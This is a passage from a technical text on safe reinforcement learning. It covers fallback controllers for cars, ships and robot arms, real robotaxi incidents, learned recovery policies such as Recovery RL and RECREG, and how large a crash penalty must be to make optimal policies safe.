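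On a motorway, a fallback that continues the journey is better than stopping in a lane. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, let an agent choose between changing lane to the left, changing to the right and driving straight on. For each option, their program plans a path of up to 2.7 seconds and compares it with every place the surrounding vehicles could reach in that time. It then adds hard braking to the end of the path to confirm that the car could still avoid a collision. The car never drives this last part. If no path passes, adaptive cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

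They trained and tested their agents on recordings of German motorway traffic. On the test recordings, agents with the safety layer caused no collisions, while those without it caused collisions in about 1% of scenarios. However, the agents with the safety layer reached their goal in only 87.5% or 75.4% of scenarios, depending on the type of neural network, compared with 95.0% and 97.1% for those without it. The collision figures measure only legal safety, which means they leave out crashes that the agent didn't cause, such as being hit from behind. These crashes are excluded because vehicles in a recording can't react to the agent's car.

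The researchers also switched the safety layer off after training. The agents that had trained with it then collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, far more than agents that had never had it. The agents trained with the layer had not experienced dangerous situations and so had not learned to deal with them. A designer therefore can't save computing time by later removing a fallback that an agent relied on in training.

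Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, trained an agent to navigate a simulated container ship under the international rules for preventing collisions. These rules often require one ship to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. A ship that stops whenever its agent is uncertain may break them, so a fallback at sea may have to steer. When a collision threatens because the other ship has not met its obligations, a last-minute manoeuvre takes priority over the usual rules.

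The program detects such an emergency by working out everywhere the other ship could be during the next 180 seconds. If its own ship could meet it there by keeping its present course and speed, an emergency controller takes over. The trigger is a predicted collision, so the controller acts before the agent runs out of permitted actions. From then on, the mask allows only the emergency action. The controller has three manoeuvres:

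- If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, it turns by 90 degrees and, if that isn't enough, later steers behind the other ship.
- If the other ship is coming from behind and a short burst of speed is certain to resolve the situation, it accelerates.
- In all other cases, it steers to a point behind the other ship's stern.

Like the robot arm, the ship has more power available in an emergency than in normal operation. Its agent may change the ship's speed by at most 0.048 metres per second each second, while the emergency controller may change it by up to 0.24.

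The protected agent never collided in the simulated tests. But Krasowski and Althoff say that they cannot verify whether the emergency manoeuvre minimises risk, because the maritime rules don't define what that means. They guarantee only that the agent follows the rules as they formalised them, and only for two ships on the open sea that know each other's exact position. With a third ship, the rules can require a ship to keep its course for one neighbour and change it for another.

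### A fallback that moves towards the centre of the safe region

Stopping can be a poor fallback for a robot arm even when nobody is nearby, because an arm that halts beside an obstacle may halt again every time its agent tries to move. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a fallback that instead moves the arm into more open space.

Their program describes each posture of the arm as a point whose coordinates are its joint angles. It samples 1,024 points from a region around the current posture and uses a simulator to check each for collisions. It then cuts off the parts of the region where collisions occur, takes new samples from what is left, and repeats this up to 12 times. If a statistical test shows with 99.5% confidence that no more than 2% of the region's volume is in collision, the agent may act within the region. Otherwise, the fallback moves the arm towards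 the *Chebyshev centre*, the point inside the region that is farthest from the nearest wall.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered bin and place it in another. With the original fallback, it completed 66% of its tasks. Although that fallback acted in only about 4% of steps, replacing it with one that stopped the arm cut the success rate to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

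This fallback does not meet the standard of the stored plan, because the program uses it when the region has failed its test, and the guarantee holds only if every region has passed. The region's centre is probably a better place than its edge, but the program hasn't verified the centre or the path to it. If the obstacles aren't moving, the arm could instead retrace the path it has just taken, which was free of collisions.

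The experiments on a real arm also leave some doubt. The arm hit an obstacle in all 25 runs without protection and in none of the 25 runs with it. That is a large improvement, but a system that collides in 11% of its runs would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 25 runs without a collision.

### Handing control back

Thumm and Althoff's robot arm returns to its agent's path as soon as a new movement and the stop after it pass the check. This keeps interruptions short, but the same rule can make other systems switch rapidly between agent and fallback. Suppose the toy car is at speed 3 with 7 free cells ahead, its agent always tries to speed up, and the fallback brakes whenever the check rejects the agent's action. The car's speed then goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. The car never hits the obstacle, but the fallback takes over three times in seven steps.

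A common remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the agent stricter than the condition for taking it away. If the agent gets control back only when its action would pass the check with 2 cells to spare, the speeds become 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the fallback takes over twice. The car now stops once unnecessarily, with 4 free cells ahead. Waiting longer to return control can slow the car's progress, but it can't make the car less safe as long as the fallback is safe to continue.

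The ship's emergency controller follows the same principle. It takes over when a collision is possible within 180 seconds and hands back control only when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than two ship's lengths distant, which is 350 metres for the simulated vessel. The manoeuvre therefore doesn't end if the two ships only briefly turn away from each other.

Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. In the lane-changing study, a car that has started to change lanes must finish, because another vehicle might have moved into the gap it left. Adaptive cruise control is then unavailable as a fallback until the car is in its new lane, so the check before the lane change has to cover the whole manoeuvre.

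Beaudin and colleagues' agent had learned its task without an obstacle in the way, and it kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle while the fallback kept pushing the arm back. This loop caused the remaining failures in their experiments on the real arm. A stricter return condition would not necessarily have broken it. A larger safety margin would slow the loop, but the agent would still choose the same path each time. To break the loop, the program has to detect the repetition and change something, for example by giving the agent a different route or calling a person after the third intervention at the same place.

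### When stopping is not safe

The toy car can stand still forever because nothing else on its road moves. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. It can circle at constant height instead, if the circle is clear of terrain and the aircraft can reach it from its present path. A valley may be too narrow for the aircraft to turn in, so the program must verify both conditions before the aircraft enters. The plan must also include a landing before the fuel or battery runs out.

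A car that stops without hitting anything can still be in an unsafe place. Suppose the toy car is at speed 3, a railway line crosses the third cell ahead, and a queue of traffic starts at the fourth. Full braking takes the car 2 cells forward and then 1, so it stops on the rails. This plan passes the check from the earlier examples because the car has 3 free cells and hits nothing. If the fourth cell were free, the car could brake twice, keep speed 1 for another step, and stop just beyond the line.

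The engineer can fix the check by removing the crossing from the list of places where a plan may end. The program then rejects any action after which the car could neither stop before the rails nor clear them. The same reasoning applies to road intersections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff built a safety layer that checks an agent's decision to cross an intersection before the car begins to cross.

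An accident in San Francisco shows how much the right fallback depends on circumstances. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her along. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults because it clears the lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. The accident concerns the design of the vehicle's fallback and is not a proven fault of reinforcement learning. If a fallback involves moving the vehicle, the system should carry it out only after confirming that no one is underneath or attached to it.

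In the second incident, staying put was the problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of Waymo robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A post by Stanford CIS notes that some were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

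Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dark traffic lights by treating it as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the San Francisco outage. Cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing, however. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a company statement saying that a spike in these requests delayed its responses and added to congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later instructed the whole fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves.

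Stopping to ask for help works well for one car, but the number of staff limits how many cars can do it at once. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. A power cut can easily cause such a surge because it turns off the traffic lights at many junctions at once. It may also disable the network the cars use to ask for help. Testing each car separately would not reveal either problem.

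Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". That fairly describes the delayed responses, but the design of the fallback contributed to them by making the cars depend on an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announces that the cars will receive more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and that the company will revise its emergency procedures. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal, that regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, when hundreds of stationary cars could do much more harm than they did in a power cut.

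### Checklist for a valid fallback

An engineer can check a fallback against the following conditions before deployment. If one doesn't hold, the engineer should either change the fallback or restrict the system to situations where the condition holds.

- The fallback works from every state in which the program may call on it, including the first state after a restart.
- The program has a verified fallback in memory before it carries out the agent's action, and can start it even if the solver crashes.
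- The verification covers the whole manoeuvre up to its final state, with the worst disturbances and the movements of others that the model allows.
- The system can safely hold the final state until help arrives or conditions improve. For a vehicle, the final position is not on rails, in a junction or in the path of emergency services.
- The real brakes, motors and sensors perform at least as well as the verification assumes. The engineer has measured them under poor conditions, such as worn brakes on a wet road.
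- The event that triggers the fallback doesn't also disable something it needs, such as the power supply, a sensor or the link to a remote operator.
- The fallback still works if every system in the fleet uses it at the same time.
- After a collision, the program checks whether moving could injure someone before it starts any manoeuvre that moves the system.
- A written rule determines when the agent gets control back, and another ends any repeated switching between agent and fallback.
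- The fallback remains active after training, and every use of it appears in the log.

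## Acting when nothing can be verified as safe

A stored plan can stop working after the program has verified it. Suppose the toy car is at speed 4 with 6 free cells and a stored plan to brake, and then something pushes the obstacle one cell closer. Now no action, including braking, can stop the car in time. A program that restarts in the middle of a movement has a similar problem because it has no plan in memory. In both cases, the program still has to choose an action, so it needs a way to compare actions that have all failed the check.

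### Objectives that pick different actions

At speed 4 with 5 free cells, braking is the obvious choice because it leads to the latest and gentlest crash, on the third step at speed 1 instead of the second at speed 3 or 4. Two extra options make the choice harder:

- The car can swerve into the next lane. A bend hides part of that lane, and there is a 20% chance that the car hits a stationary vehicle there on the first step, at speed 4. Otherwise the lane is clear and the car can stop.
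- The car can turn onto an icy track that ends at a wall after 12 cells. Its brakes do not work on ice, so it moves 4 cells on each of three steps and hits the wall at speed 4 on the fourth.

The table assumes two rules, one against collisions and a less important one against leaving the lane.

| Objective | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of a crash | Swerve | 20%, against 100% for the others |
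| Longest guaranteed time before a crash | Icy track | Three steps, against two for braking and none for swerving |
| Lowest possible impact speed in the worst case | Brake | Speed 1, against speed 4 for the others |
| Fewest rules broken | Brake | One, against an average of 1.2 for swerving and two for the track |
| Most important rule broken least often | Swerve | It breaks the collision rule one time in five |
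| Quickest return to a state with safe actions | Swerve | One step, if the lane is clear |

Which action causes the "least severe harm" depends on how the designer measures harm. Swerving has a lower average impact speed than braking, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 compared with 1. But the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, and the average squared speed is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 for swerving and 1 for braking, so braking is better by that measure.

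Minimising the probability of failure makes sense when every failure is about equally bad, as when an aircraft flies into a mountain. Gaining time helps only if something useful can happen in that time, such as a pedestrian jumping clear. On the icy track, nothing useful happens in the extra step, and the car hits much harder. Returning quickly to safe actions suits limits that a system can exceed temporarily, such as a maximum motor temperature.

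A single objective is rarely enough to choose a fallback action, because it often leaves ties. If a crash is unavoidable, for example, braking and holding speed have the same crash probability, so the agent needs a second objective, such as minimizing impact speed, to choose between them.

### Ranking the rules

A designer can combine several rules by ranking them. The program scores every action on the most important rule and keeps those with the best score. It then does the same with the remaining actions for each lower-ranked rule. At least one action remains after each step, so the method always produces an action, even when every action breaks every rule.

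The wording of the top rule can change which action the car takes. If the rule forbids all collisions equally, the car swerves. Suppose instead that it forbids hitting an occupied vehicle, the obstacle ahead is an empty van, and the vehicle behind the bend has people in it. Swerving then has a 20% chance of breaking the top rule, while braking and taking the icy track cannot break it. The second rule, against hitting anything, ranks braking and the icy track equally, so a third rule that minimises impact speed selects braking.

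A strict ranking also lets a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule outweigh a huge difference on a lower one. If the program estimates the risks of two actions at 10.0% and 10.1%, it takes the first even if it leads to a far harder impact. The difference may be only estimation error. The usual remedy is a tolerance, which keeps every action within, say, one percentage point of the best under consideration. The tolerance should be at least as large as the likely error, but the program can accept that much extra risk at every step, so the total extra risk may exceed one point.

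Krasowski and Althoff's simulated ship follows a short, strict ranking of rules, in which avoiding an imminent collision comes before the ordinary rules about who gives way. The alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the violations, as a reward penalty does. Many small harms can then outweigh a large one, which cannot happen under a strict ranking.

### Learning a recovery policy

The methods so far need a model that predicts where each action leads, which a robot that sees its surroundings only through a camera may not have. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning the emergency response from experience instead. It has a *task policy* that maximises the reward and a *recovery policy* that only reduces risk. A neural network called the *risk critic* determines which policy acts.

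The critic estimates the risk of an action by working backwards from failures:

risk(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ_risk × the average risk at the next step.

Here γ_risk is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for rewards. After each move, the training program compares the network's estimate for the old state with the formula's right-hand side and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, without using the task reward. In use, the task policy proposes an action, and if the critic's estimate is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead.

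Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates many short action sequences and starts the sequence with the lowest total risk.

The settings γ_risk and ε_risk determine how early the recovery policy takes over. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γ_risk to the power k. The researchers used a γ_risk of 0.8 and an ε_risk threshold of 0.3 on a simple navigation task, and 0.5 and 0.15 on a maze. If the toy car holds speed with 9 free cells, it crashes on the fourth step. With the navigation settings, the risk is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes in time. With the maze settings, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 0.06, so the critic allows the action. The risk of holding speed first exceeds the maze threshold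 at 5 free cells, when the car can no longer stop.

Discounting can also make the recovery policy choose a worse action. With a γ_risk of 0.5, the three options from earlier have risks of 0.125 for braking, 0.1 for swerving and 0.0625 for the icy track. The policy therefore picks the icy track, where a crash at full speed is certain, because that crash comes last. Setting γ_risk close to 1 would prevent this, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that large values spread the estimated risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

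The Recovery RL paper tested its method on six simulated tasks. Four involved steering around obstacles, one of them using camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. The paper also tested the method on a surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. It measured performance by the number of successes per violation, where a violation means hitting or toppling something. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best of five earlier methods, which trained one policy for both task and safety. On the real robot, it scored about three times higher, though with only three runs per method.

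The comparison is reasonably fair, since the researchers tuned every method for the same measure. But a robot with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores about the same as one with 100 successes and 10 violations. An engineer who can tolerate only a few crashes should look at the number of violations instead.

### Guarantees for a learned backup

Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees for Recovery RL to future work. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) provide some in *RECREG*. Like Recovery RL, RECREG trains a task policy and a separate safety policy, which it calls the backup policy, but it defines risk differently. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of letting the combined system continue, while RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy permanently.

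For example, if a car with 10 free cells ahead holds speed 4, it has 6 cells left, and a good backup policy can still stop it. RECREG therefore gives the action a risk of zero. If the combined system is still poorly trained and holds speed again half the time, the Recovery RL critic would give the same action an undiscounted risk of at least 50%. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that such estimates cause unnecessary interventions.

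The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever failing. Its training does not discount later failures, so a crash in four steps counts as much as a crash in one. Given the three options from earlier, it would swerve and accept a 20% risk. However, it ignores severity. If the car can only brake or hold speed, and a crash is certain either way, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides between an impact at speed 1 and one at speed 4.

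RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier. In the video game *Seaquest*, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The program adds a counter to the state, so that states that break the rule are treated like any other failure state.

To limit the total risk to ε, the designer gives each step a risk budget, such as ε/T in an episode of T steps. The agent can take its proposed action only if that action's risk is below the step's budget. Goodall and Belardinelli prove in their first theorem that the probability of failure is at most ε, whatever the agent proposes, if the budgets add up to no more than ε and the backup policy's own risk from every initial state is below ε.

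The second condition excludes situations where no safe action exists. If the car starts at speed 4 with 5 free cells, the backup policy's risk is 100%, so the theorem does not apply. RECREG would still run the backup policy there, but only as a best effort.

The budget also covers only the agent's own actions, so the total risk can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 5% over ten steps, and the first step has a 4% risk whatever the system does. Both conditions can hold, since 4% is below 5%. The shield rejects the agent's first action because its risk exceeds the budget of 0.5% per step, and the backup policy acts instead, with the same 4% risk. If the agent then takes a risk of just under 0.5% at each of the other nine steps, the total comes to about 8%. Subtracting the initial risk from the budget would fix this. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a running budget that deducts the immediate risk at each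 step, which would also work if it counted the backup policy's steps.

The method has three versions. The exact version uses the true probability of every outcome, the model-based version estimates these probabilities by counting, and the model-free version learns the risks directly. The table shows their results on a small Pac-Man game in which the agent had to avoid a ghost in at least 99% of games. Eating the only piece of food earned one point.

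| Method | Games without a collision | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no protection | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

Only the exact version met the requirement. The model-based version came close, but its agent almost never reached the food. The theory helps explain why learning was so hard. To guarantee safety, the model-based version must try each action in each state a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)² × the number of states, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead and ε′ is the permitted error. The game has 8,124 states, and the researchers used an H of 20 and an ε′ of 0.0005. This gives more than ten trillion tries per action and state, even before a further logarithmic factor, so the guarantee is correct in principle but can't be achieved in practice for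 a game of this size.

The learned versions did better in simpler environments. On a slippery grid with a required safety of 95%, both stayed safe in 99.8% of episodes. On a smaller grid, the model-free version stayed safe in about 98% of episodes under each of three rules. That meets the 97.5% requirement given in the description of the environment, but not the 99% listed in the results tables.

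Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for camera images, which uses a neural network to predict what happens next. In *Seaquest*, it cut violations of the surfacing rule by about 86% compared with an unprotected agent and scored slightly higher on average. Under another rule, which largely describes good play anyway, it cut violations by only 16%. These figures are averages over five training runs.

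### When the system can recover from a violation

Recovery RL ends an episode at the first violation, and RECREG treats every failure as permanent. But a car that enters a slow zone at speed 4 can exceed the limit for a few steps and then return to it. Some methods handle such cases by using one objective where the rules can be kept and another where they can't.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the violation in each state by a number h, which is zero or less when the state is safe. The value V_h of a state is the largest h the system will reach from that state onward, so the system stays safe if V_h is zero or less. The *largest feasible set*, also called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some policy can achieve this. The agent maximises its reward while staying inside this set, and minimises V_h when it is outside.

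That second objective can leave the agent with no reason to improve. Suppose the speed limit in the slow zone is 1, and h is the amount by which the car exceeds it. A car that enters at speed 4 already has an h of 3. Its worst violation is 3 whether it brakes at once or stays at speed 4 forever, so both score the same.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead adds up the violations, discounting later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, braking scores 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61, while holding speed forever scores 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the agent now has a clear reason to brake. Under some assumptions, the method guarantees that the agent returns to the feasible set whenever it can, with the smallest discounted sum of violations along the way.

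Minimizing the discounted sum of violations doesn't always give the fastest return to safety. A robot in an overheated room might have a short way out that exceeds its temperature limit by 5 degrees for two steps, and a longer one that exceeds it by 1 degree for four. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sums are 9.5 and 3.4, so the robot takes the longer way. If its battery is about to fail, the designer may prefer an objective that favors the faster exit.

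Both methods depend on knowing which states are feasible. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge. If the agent wrongly classes speed 4 with 5 free cells as feasible, it keeps pursuing reward when it should be reducing the impact. If it wrongly classes a feasible state as infeasible, it gives up reward unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful.

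### Handing over to a person

A program with no safe action could also call a human operator. The operator has to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide what to do and move the controls, and a remote connection adds delay. All of this must finish while the operator can still prevent the failure, so the deadline comes before the failure itself.

If a handover takes h steps and the car holds speed v throughout, the alarm must sound while at least v × h + v(v−1)/2 cells ahead are free. A four-step handover at speed 4 needs 16 + 6 = 22 free cells, so calling the operator with only 5 can't prevent the crash.

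The car needs much less warning if it doesn't wait for the operator. At speed 4 with 22 free cells, it can sound the alarm, brake to a standstill within 6 cells and then wait as long as necessary. When the car can't avoid a crash, it should immediately sound the alarm and start its least harmful action. The program should keep control until the operator deliberately takes over, so that the car is controlled at every step. A foot that happens to be resting on the accelerator should not cancel the braking.

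Handover to a human works best when a system is slow or has already stopped. Krasowski and Althoff's ship predicts collisions up to 180 seconds ahead, which could give an officer on the bridge time to act. Handover is a poor option when the connection may fail, when many machines are likely to request help at once, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco, or when the operator can see less than the program. An operator who has been idle for hours may also take longer to respond than they did in a test.

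Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor for tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. They base this on the finding that the recovery policy was usually already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger. But they do not report how many steps passed between the recovery policy taking over and the violation, and a supervisor could not have helped if there were only one or two.

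### Too little practice where it counts

A learned recovery policy has to work in states that the system seldom visits. As the agent improves, it enters these states even less often, so the recovery policy gets less training in them. The policy may then be least reliable in the rare emergencies it is meant to handle.

Some results from Recovery RL seem to support this objection. In the maze, 83% to 86% of violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, depending on the kind of policy. In the block task without a moving obstacle, the figures were 95% and 98%. However, these percentages don't measure how often the policy failed. If it took over 1,000 times and prevented 990 violations, it would still have been in control during all ten that remained. The critic may also be partly responsible, because Recovery RL counts a violation against the recovery policy even if the critic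 activated it too late. On the real robot, the policy was never in control when a violation occurred, which suggests that the critic was the weak part there.

One solution is to create the missing experience on purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues steered their robots into obstacles before training began. For the surgical robot, they recorded 6,000 moves, of which 649 ended in a violation. In the block task, the method did much worse without this preparation, but 1,000 recorded moves were enough for good results. Deliberate crashes are acceptable when the obstacles are plastic, but a car that could hit pedestrians would have to practise in a simulator. There the engineer can start as many episodes as necessary in dangerous states, including all ten states from which the toy car cannot recover.

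A program can also learn more from each experience. If a rule depends on a counter, such as the 30 steps allowed for surfacing, RECREG learns from one move of the submarine what would have happened at every value of the counter. When Goodall and Belardinelli switched this off on one of the grids, the backup policy learned more slowly and the agent was less safe. The technique helps only with rare counter values, not with places the agent has never visited.

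Planning offers a third way to cope with sparse experience. In the block tasks, the recovery policy that simulated action sequences did much better than the one that learned direct responses. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. But planning still relies on a learned model of movement, which may also be wrong in unfamiliar states.

Even with these replies, the learned recovery policy still needs a direct test. The engineer can save every state in which it took over, restart a simulator from each one, and compare the policy with a simple rule such as full braking. If the recovery policy causes more crashes or harder ones, the simple rule should replace it. For the toy car at speed 4 with 5 free cells, the policy passes only if the impact is at speed 1, the lowest that any policy can achieve.

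## Calculating how large the penalty must be

At speed 4 with 9 free cells, holding speed and crashing returns 8.32 points, while the best safe course returns 8.05. No fallback action changes this order, but a penalty for crashing can reverse it if it outweighs the 0.27-point difference. The crash comes on the fourth move, where a discount factor of 0.9 reduces a penalty p to 0.729p, so any p above 0.27/0.729 ≈ 0.37 is enough in this state. Designers rarely know the best return of every course from every state, so they need a formula that requires less information.

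### Comparing the best crash with the worst safe course

Thomas and colleagues derive a formula for the penalty from the smallest and largest rewards the agent can receive in one step (r_min and r_max), the discount factor γ, and the time to failure T. In their version of the task, a crash puts the agent in a state it can never leave, where it loses c points at every step.

Suppose failure follows at most n moves after the agent chooses an unsafe action, counting that action as the first move. At best, the agent earns r_max on all n moves and loses c at every later step. Adding up the discounted terms gives a return of at most

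[r_max(1 − γⁿ) − cγⁿ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if this second amount is larger than the first, which is true when

c > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max.

Thomas and colleagues use n = T, which is one step too few under their own definition of T. They count T from the moment the system enters an irrecoverable state, but the unsafe move that takes it there comes one step earlier, so n should be T + 1. With n = T, the penalty can be too small to make the unsafe course worse than staying safe. Suppose an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 point by moving to an irrecoverable state and another point on the next move, which ends in failure. Here T = 1. With γ = 0.9, c = 0.12 satisfies the published condition, but the unsafe course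 then returns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 0.12/0.1 = 0.93, compared with 0 for staying safe. With n = 2, c must be above 0.235, which makes the unsafe course return less than 0.

The error does not necessarily affect their own program, which looks 10 steps ahead and uses 10 in place of the unknown T. They recommend looking further ahead than T, and looking just one step further is enough to correct the formula.

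A one-off penalty of c/(1 − γ) has the same effect as losing c at every step forever. The table gives both amounts for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column includes the missing step.

| γ | T | Per-step penalty, n = T | One-off penalty, n = T | One-off penalty, n = T + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
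| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 | 2,146 |

The toy car has a T of 3, so the first row would apply if its rewards ran from 0 to 1. Because the car can earn up to 4 points per step, the penalty is four times the amount in that row. The corrected one-off penalty is 16.4 for γ = 0.99 and 21 for γ = 0.9.

The required penalty depends on when the code applies it. In the formula, the agent first receives the penalty one step after the move that causes the crash. Many programs instead subtract it from the reward for that move, so the penalty only has to be γ times as large (18.9 instead of 21 for the car), though the larger amount also works.

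### Long delays and negative rewards

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts future losses exponentially. A loss that arrives n steps after a decision counts for only γⁿ of its size, so the designer has to divide by γⁿ to offset the discount. The required penalty roughly doubles with every 7 steps of delay when γ = 0.9, and with every 69 steps when γ = 0.99. For T = 50, the one-off penalty must be 2,146 when γ = 0.9 but only 67 when γ = 0.99.

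Instead of raising γ, the designer can apply the penalty earlier. *Safe Value Functions* describes a robot that drives off a shelf and breaks when it hits the floor. When one event leads to another like this, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one, here crossing the edge. For the car, the program could end the episode and apply the penalty as soon as the car enters an irrecoverable state. That reduces n from 4 to 1 and the penalty from 21 to 4.4. The program needs a list of the irrecoverable states, which backward pruning can supply. The agent also gets no practice in emergency braking, because every episode ends before the emergency begins.

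Negative rewards can raise the required penalty even more than a long delay. Designers often subtract a point per step to make an agent hurry. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the required one-off penalty rises from 11.7 to 111.7. An agent that loses one point per step forever has a return of −100, so a crash that ends those losses can be worth up to 100 points to it. Raising γ increases the weight of future losses, so with γ = 0.999 the penalty must exceed 1,011.

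If every safe course of action never ends, the designer can avoid the problem by adding one point to the reward for every step before failure. This raises the return of all safe courses equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. In a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal, the same change would reward the agent for taking longer to get there.

### Why a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

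Massiani and colleagues derive their own threshold for a one-off penalty:

p* = [R_U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here R_U is the largest reward available outside the viability kernel, and V_min is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe policy. R_in is the smallest reward for a move that keeps the system inside the kernel, and R_out is the largest reward for any other move.

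For rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and a V_min of 0, the threshold is 12.7, while Thomas and colleagues get 10.6. Counting the unsafe move accounts for 1.1 of the difference. The other 1 is for a last reward that the agent may collect in the step where it fails. The toy car earns nothing in that step, so its designer can subtract that 1 from the threshold.

Any penalty p above this threshold provably makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is possible, and these policies achieve the highest return that any safe policy can. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on p. Once p is large enough to put the return of every unsafe policy below that of the best safe one, raising it further only lowers the returns of unsafe policies. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that T is finite.

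The threshold guarantees safety but can be far higher than necessary. Comparing the best safe and unsafe courses from every state of the toy car, with γ = 0.9, shows that the largest penalty is needed at speed 4 with 8 free cells. If the car holds its speed, it covers all 8 cells in two moves and then crashes, for a return of 4 + 3.6 − 0.81p. The best safe course covers 3, 2, 2 and 1 cells, for a return of 7.15. A penalty of 0.56 on the crashing move is therefore enough in every state, while the formula of Thomas and colleagues, corrected and with the same timing, gives 18.9. The formula is based on a comparison between a car that earns 4 points on every move before crashing and a safe car that earns nothing, but no state offers that choice.

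Massiani and colleagues also tried three different rewards, with a γ of 0.6, on a simulated satellite that could fail by crashing or by drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at its target position, a penalty of 1 was enough, and in theory any positive amount would have worked. When they rewarded it for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect points while flying past the target towards failure. The third reward was never positive and gave the satellite negative reward for high speed and for using its thruster, which required a penalty of 136. A designer who finds that a task needs a huge penalty should therefore look at the rewards first.

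If the penalty is large enough, the value function can also be used to tell safe states from irrecoverable ones. With a penalty of 21 on the crashing move, the toy car's state at speed 4 with 5 free cells has a value of −12.2, while the same speed with 6 free cells has a value of 5.6. Every state from which the car can still stop has a value of at least zero, and every irrecoverable state has a negative value. If safe states can also have negative values, the threshold must be below zero. For the satellite with the third reward, it had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, so a small error in the estimated values could have caused states to be misclassified.

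Thomas and colleagues use the same idea when the agent has to learn how its environment works. In their theory, the agent considers a set of possible next states and assumes the worst one will occur. If the set always contains the true next state and some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), their theorem guarantees that the highest-valued action is safe. In their experiments, they averaged over the predictions instead, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

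The proofs also don't cover the errors of a neural network. If a network has to represent values around −2,000, an error of 0.1% is 2 points, much more than the 0.27-point difference between holding and braking at 9 free cells. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, both for this reason and because large penalties can discourage exploration. They leave open whether a finite penalty always suffices when a network approximates the values.

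### Why a penalty can't set a level of risk

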